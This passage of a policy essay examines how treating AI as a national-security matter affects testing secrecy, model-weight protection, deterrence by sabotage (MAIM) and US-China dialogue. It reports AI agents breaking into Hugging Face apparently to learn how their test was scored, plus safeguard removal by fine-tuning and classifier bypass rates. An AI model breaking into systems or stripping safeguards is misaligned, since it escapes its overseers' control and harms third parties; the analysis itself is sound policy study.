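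Classification made this safeguard possible. It let people who knew the right answers write the questions, and kept the test from being useful to a bomb-maker. But independent researchers, customers and most of Anthropic's own employees cannot examine the list or the full results, so they cannot tell whether the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that got through were trivial or the most dangerous ones. If each attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 13 times would have about an even chance of getting past the classifier at least once. In practice, similar attempts would tend to fail together, and repeated ones might attract attention.

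The case for secrecy does not transfer easily from nuclear weapons to other dangers. Governments have most of the expertise on nuclear weapons, but many of the best hackers work outside government, which makes the classified threshold in Trump's June order harder to defend. Researchers who study loss of control mostly work in companies, universities and non-profit groups. If officials classified tests for loss of control, they would shut out many of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

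#### Restricted publication

Publishing a report on a weakness in a model helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, so security researchers usually give the company time, often 90 days, before they publish. Halting publication indefinitely protects against the same attackers, but it also prevents customers, smaller developers and outside researchers from learning about weaknesses that no longer need to be kept secret.

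An institute can publish test results while keeping the questions secret. CAISI used some private tests on DeepSeek's models and published the scores. The British institute's findings also reach the public through developers' documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, but none from CAISI.

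This still leaves the developer to decide how to describe a failure. If the government publishes nothing, a company can quote the praise and leave out the criticism, and neither its customers nor its rivals can correct it. Confidentiality has one advantage, because a developer may show officials a model weeks before launch only if it trusts them not to reveal its plans. This justifies withholding the findings until launch, but not for long afterwards.

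#### Limits on foreign staff

These limits respond to a real risk of theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the computing systems Google uses for AI. But a security clearance generally requires American citizenship, so classified safety work excludes even foreigners whom nobody suspects.

The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those who took theirs in the United States. A developer that assigned safety work by nationality would lose many of the employees able to dispute its claims.

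As worded, the June letter barring foreigners from Anthropic's models applied even to testers at the British institute, who had found vulnerabilities in those models. Exempting allied governments' testers would have reduced security very little.

#### Protection of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. In 2023, Qi and other researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company could monitor or close. OpenAI could not monitor or shut down a stolen copy, so most other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure.

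The RAND report that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its safety policy recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and guarding against insiders. These measures reduce the risk of theft but make access harder for outside evaluators. Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model may miss a hidden tendency that they could find by examining its internal workings. A developer could let them work inside its secure facility, but the developer would then control what they could take out.

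Anyone can download and examine an open model such as GLM-5.2, so nobody can recall it. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. If open Chinese models stay that close, protecting the weights of American models will delay attackers by only some months before they can get similar capabilities free. That delay is still valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws.

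### Whether the narrower mandates cover the worst risks

Supporters of the change argue that weapons and cyberattacks could kill far more people than a biased chatbot, and that a small agency has to set priorities. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed CAISI's attention to security vulnerabilities in both American and foreign models. Security agencies can also offer secret knowledge and secure facilities, as the NNSA did.

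The claim that a security focus brings more money is weaker. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts a temporary loan. The British institute was well funded before it changed its name, since the taskforce it grew from received £100 million in 2023. The American institute has been renamed twice without receiving a comparable sum, though one draft bill would authorise $100 million.

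In AI Now's response to the renaming of the British institute, Khlaaf (2025) accepted that closer work with the defence ministry might uncover risks in military AI. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The institute has found vulnerabilities, which suggests that its checks are not superficial. Her concern about independence remains, however, because the institute depends on developers for access and Anthropic contributes to its alignment fund.

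Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the American administration presents model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His view fits the record well. Other agencies could in principle take over those subjects, but a consumer regulator would struggle without the institutes' technical staff and early access to models.

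The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a difficult case for both sides. Any security agency would investigate such a cyberattack, but no hostile government or criminal planned it. The AI agents responsible seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test would be scored. Testers who check only whether a model helps attackers could have missed this cause. The British institute still researches this kind of behaviour, but CAISI's written mandate does not mention it.

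Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made in the process. Evaluators need the full record of what the agent did to catch such a mistake. Developers hold those records, and national security is rarely a reason to keep failures on ordinary tasks like booking a flight secret.

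## Whether a security framing can make AI development safer

Treating AI as a security matter has made American government testing more secretive, but it could still make AI development safer overall. Security agencies have money, legal powers and knowledge that most regulators lack. Much depends on what they regard as the threat, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain why with a distinction from Buzan and Wæver. When two countries fear the same thing, such as terrorists with a biological weapon, each protects the other by protecting itself, but when they fear each other, whatever makes one feel safer will alarm the other.

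### What security agencies can add

Security agencies can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from the Commission's proposal to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. The June letter was probably a poor use of the ability to act quickly, but a government would need that ability if it discovered that a public model was giving out workable instructions for making a pathogen.

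Defence departments also have far more money than testing institutes. The American defence budget is about $900 billion a year, so 0.01% of it would be $90 million, nine times what CAISSI receives. So far, CAISSI's turn towards security has not brought it funding on that scale.

The case for a security framing is strongest for protection against theft. A company cannot match a foreign intelligence service, but a government can warn it about particular spies and help to vet its staff. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the US government made developers protect their models' weights from China, criminals and terrorists would also find the weights harder to get. Similarly, a country that required safeguards against biological weapons for its own protection would reduce the danger to everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think many states share an interest in keeping their monopoly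 on force, which a terrorist group with powerful AI or an uncontrollable AI system could threaten.

In all these examples, safety and national strength require the same measures. The two goals conflict when safety requires a developer to slow down. An agency that believes China is close behind has a strong reason to guard a new model's weights, but little reason to delay the model.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

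Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to turn rivalry itself into a reason for restraint. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors are Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both long-standing voices for beating China. They call their mechanism Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower held back because the other could destroy it in return. The mechanism has five steps:

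1. A state begins a project to build superintelligence. Its rivals fear that it will use the result to dominate them, or that it will lose control of it.
2. A rival detects the project, for instance through spies, satellite images or hacking.
3. The rival threatens to disable it. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.
4. The first state expects to lose the project, so it stops, or stays below the level that its rivals will tolerate.
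5. The rivals face the same threat, so they hold back too.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist between the major powers and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that such a standoff could arise by default and that the threat of attack alone might lead countries to police their own projects.

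If MAIM worked, it would remove the usual objection to a pause, that a rival would use the time to catch up. As *Against racing to AGI* notes, a country in a race wants to slow only its adversary, but mutual deterrence slows both sides. A government would also have a new reason to restrain its own companies, because an overambitious developer could provoke an attack on the country.

### What deterrence would need

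According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. They also need a similar idea of which projects go too far. The threat must be believable, so each government has to seem willing to risk war to stop the other's project.

The more completely a government expects the winner to dominate, the more reliable its rivals' sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose that a project costs 2 units and is worth 10 if it succeeds. A state that cares only about the average result will start it unless its rivals have more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If they detect 90 per cent of such projects and disable 85 per cent of those they detect, they stop only about 77 per cent, so the project is still worth starting. If success is worth 20, they must stop more than 90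 per cent. These numbers are invented, and fear of retaliation would make deterrence easier.

Detection would be as difficult as verifying a treaty on training, and a rival would also struggle to decide when to attack. Companies improve their models every few months, and there may be no single release that looks dangerous enough to justify bombing a data centre. MAIM therefore suits one large, visible project, such as a new Manhattan Project, much better than the current competition between companies.

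*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotage: the Allies' attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These cases show that governments will sabotage dangerous projects, but not that two great powers will restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

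*Against racing to AGI* objects that MAIM could become unstable as security improves. AI may make surveillance so good that covert sabotage stops working. If data centres also became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which could easily start a war. Some measures developers need to prevent theft, such as isolated networks and staff checks, would therefore weaken the mildest forms of deterrence. The conflict is only partial, since a saboteur could cut a data centre's power without access to the model weights.

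States could also misread each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it. After the Hugging Face break-in, another danger is that American AI agents could break into a Chinese developer's computers by accident, and officials in Beijing could easily take this for the first stage of an attack.

Leicht questions the premise that security services will take a leading part in AI development. He notes that Schmidt himself had warned, in a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, that unequal access to powerful AI could lead to armed conflict before one side gained a decisive advantage.

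### Why a shared danger loses out to a national one

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that states would usually fail to cooperate against dangers to humanity. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that security policy should protect humankind from dangers of its own making that could end civilisation. He warned that treating such dangers as national-security problems could make them worse.

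The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the summary of his doctoral dissertation, which develops a theory of "macrosecuritisation failure". This happens when someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger. No world government can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

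Leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, humanity is at risk from the technology and countries must restrain themselves together. In the other, the nation is at risk from a rival that may master the technology first. Sears argues that three things decide which account prevails:

- how stable the balance of power between states is;
- how powerful the people promoting each account are at home, and what they want;
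- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

When these favour the national account, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology.

His first main case is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* recounts that scientists began campaigning for world control before the first atomic test. The attempt ended with the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, quotes Bernard Baruch telling the delegates that they had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead".

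Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its UN veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each side wanted the order that would protect it if the other cheated. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody carried it out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

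Baruch spoke of humanity's survival, but his terms reflected American security interests. All three of Sears's conditions seem to have worked against agreement. America had a nuclear monopoly that everyone expected to end, and the scientists had less influence than the officials who wanted to keep it. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

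Matthew Rendall wrote that post to summarise his article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears. He argues that such failures become harder to reverse over time. In 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. By the time most accepted that it did, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on it. The yearly risk of nuclear war may also be low enough for each government to leave the problem to the next, even though a 1 per cent annual risk compounds to about 63 per cent over a century. Rendall thinks AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brings immediate benefits and only a small additional danger.

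### What differed when states did cooperate

Sears also studied the negotiations over biological weapons between 1968 and 1972, which went better. President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the convention banning such weapons opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted 20 years later. The convention had no inspections that might have caught this.

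| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1972 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected military advantage | Decisive | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Large, and possibly decisive |
| Balance between the two leading powers | An American monopoly that would not last | Secure nuclear forces on both sides | An American lead, with China close behind |
| Commercial loss from restraint | Small | Almost none | Very large |
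| Way to catch cheating | Inspections, which the two sides never agreed | None | No agreed method |
| Result | No control | A ban that the Soviet Union broke | Early talks |

The ban on biological weapons succeeded as far as it did mainly because the great powers gave up little by accepting it. The weapons were unreliable, both sides already had a nuclear deterrent, and the weapons' spread would mostly have helped weaker countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the convention. In this case, treating the weapons as a national security problem was a first step towards treating them as a shared one.

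The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer fits the same explanation. No country gained power by releasing ozone-depleting chemicals, and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

These cases suggest that the perceived advantage matters more than the words leaders use. Stalin wanted a bomb because the Americans had one, and a more inspiring speech from Baruch would probably not have changed his mind. Sears's theory allows for this, since two of his three conditions concern power and interests. But if perceived advantage matters this much, it is harder to say how much the national framing contributed to the failure.

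AI as a whole looks more like the atomic case, and restraint would also cost companies a great deal of money. But some of AI's dangers are closer to the biological case. No government gains if a model helps terrorists make a pathogen or if an AI agent escapes human control, so rival governments are more likely to agree to limit those dangers than to accept a general slowdown.

### Whether the theory fits AI

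Sears's third main case is AI since 2014. Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, has used the theory to criticise Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". The essay uses "existential" seven times, but he finds that only one use clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China.

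Futerman argues that the essay helps create the contest it claims to describe, because officials who believe that survival depends on leading in AI will race even if nobody is competing with them. This would make an international moratorium or a joint project very hard to propose. He also doubts that a government could race first and slow down later, because officials rarely stop treating something as a matter of survival just when they are winning. He wants AI safety researchers to present AI as a danger to humanity, as scientists did with some success for ozone depletion and nuclear winter.

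Word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not what effect he had. Trump's refusal of a shared slowdown, while claiming that America led "all others", fits Futerman's prediction well, but other evidence does not. Futerman expected a national framing to threaten developers' safety policies, but competition between companies better explains Anthropic's retreat from its pledge. Companies also paused some training in 2026 while Trump was still talking about winning.

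Futerman thinks the national and shared framings normally conflict. Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states present it as in their national interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a middle position, arguing that the result depends more on how leaders describe the threat and which measures they choose than on whom a policy claims to protect. The ban on biological weapons supports their view, although they accept that the framings can conflict. In their most extreme example, a country expects a rival to gain an insurmountable lead and attacks the rival's data centres first. MAIM relies on the threat of this same kind of attack to keep the peace.

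### Who would speak for humanity

Securing humanity instead of the nation would not remove the problems of security politics. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a reply to Sears also titled *Existential security*, argue that his proposal is itself a securitising move. Somebody would still have to decide what threatens humanity and which emergency measures would protect it. They fear that a "global security elite" from the most powerful countries would make those decisions and present its own interests as everyone's.

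Hobson and Corry also object that Sears mixes threat logic with risk logic. Emergency measures against a direct threat can end, but a risk may never go away, so measures against it could last indefinitely and spread into ordinary life. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which holds that some future inventions might let small groups destroy civilisation. In their view, it shows that such thinking leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing before any crime has occurred.

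Critics in Beijing and Washington suspect that Amodei's plan to slow AI down would protect American dominance or the leading companies. A system that let a few governments and companies decide who may train advanced models could well protect both while also reducing the danger from AI.

Hobson and Corry do not show that the dangers are imaginary, and they credit Sears with making hidden assumptions explicit. Their argument is strongest against giving a world authority open-ended powers, and weaker against a narrow treaty with public limits, which any country could examine before joining.

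### Returning AI to ordinary politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred desecuritisation, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into public debate. They saw security as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics.

Leicht argues that once AI development becomes a security matter, a government can withdraw decisions about risk from public scrutiny, turn a commercial race into a military one, and dismiss outside experts by saying that they do not know what the secret systems can do. He expects these changes to be irreversible, because officials will keep their secrets and companies will keep their defence contracts. To resist them, he proposes an alliance of free-market technologists, opponents of foreign arms races, and safety advocates.

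The events of June 2026 support his worry about irreversibility, because officials kept a role in Anthropic's testing and releases after the emergency controls ended. Desecuritisation would therefore require public rules and a way to challenge them, as well as an end to the emergency.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose that governments change their approach gradually. Governments would first treat AI's dangers as risks to manage continuously, rather than as threats from an enemy, and then bring that work into conventional policy, where they could weigh safety against other goods and revise the rules. Internationally, they would need to build trust, manage risks by open and common standards, and update the rules as the technology changed.

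Regulation can be strict without a security framing. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show regulators that new medicines are safe before selling them, and that requirement did not depend on claims about national survival. California's law on frontier AI developers and the EU's AI Act take the same general approach.

The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Congress has debated a national AI law for years without passing one, while models have improved every few months. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also admit that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to monitor their own behaviour. A practical compromise would keep a narrow emergency power, with published grounds, an expiry date and review by a judge, and leave the rest to ordinary law. Anthropic's draft bill has some of these features.

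### The US-China dialogue as a test

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 was an early test of whether two rivals could also treat AI as a shared danger. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a separate channel for dealing with incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

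Beijing also spoke well of the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement, as Reuters reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of "super intelligence".

The two governments also had different priorities. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that China stressed human control of advanced systems, while Trump opposed new rules that might slow development. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed AI agents going out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A country can treat either one as a danger without treating the other country as an enemy.

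On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a speech in which Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He said they expected to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping humans in command, but his speech is not evidence that officials had already discussed these subjects. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

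Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover serious accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested it could be used if an AI agent got into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

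The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that might start a war. That agreement did not limit their arsenals, and an AI channel could similarly prevent a war over a misunderstanding without slowing anyone's research. It would be especially useful if either country relied on threats of sabotage, because a quick explanation could stop it from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack.

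So far the dialogue mostly fits Sears's theory. Neither government has given up a project or accepted a limit on training, and the United States tightened its chip controls again in November. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thought talks could still build some confidence and help both sides understand the risks.

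The channel would probably first affect what developers disclose. Triolo says that each government must first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must then agree on when to tell each other. In the United States, federal incident reporting is still largely voluntary. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. An American company that reported an escaped AI agent to its government would have to accept that the Chinese government might learn of it.
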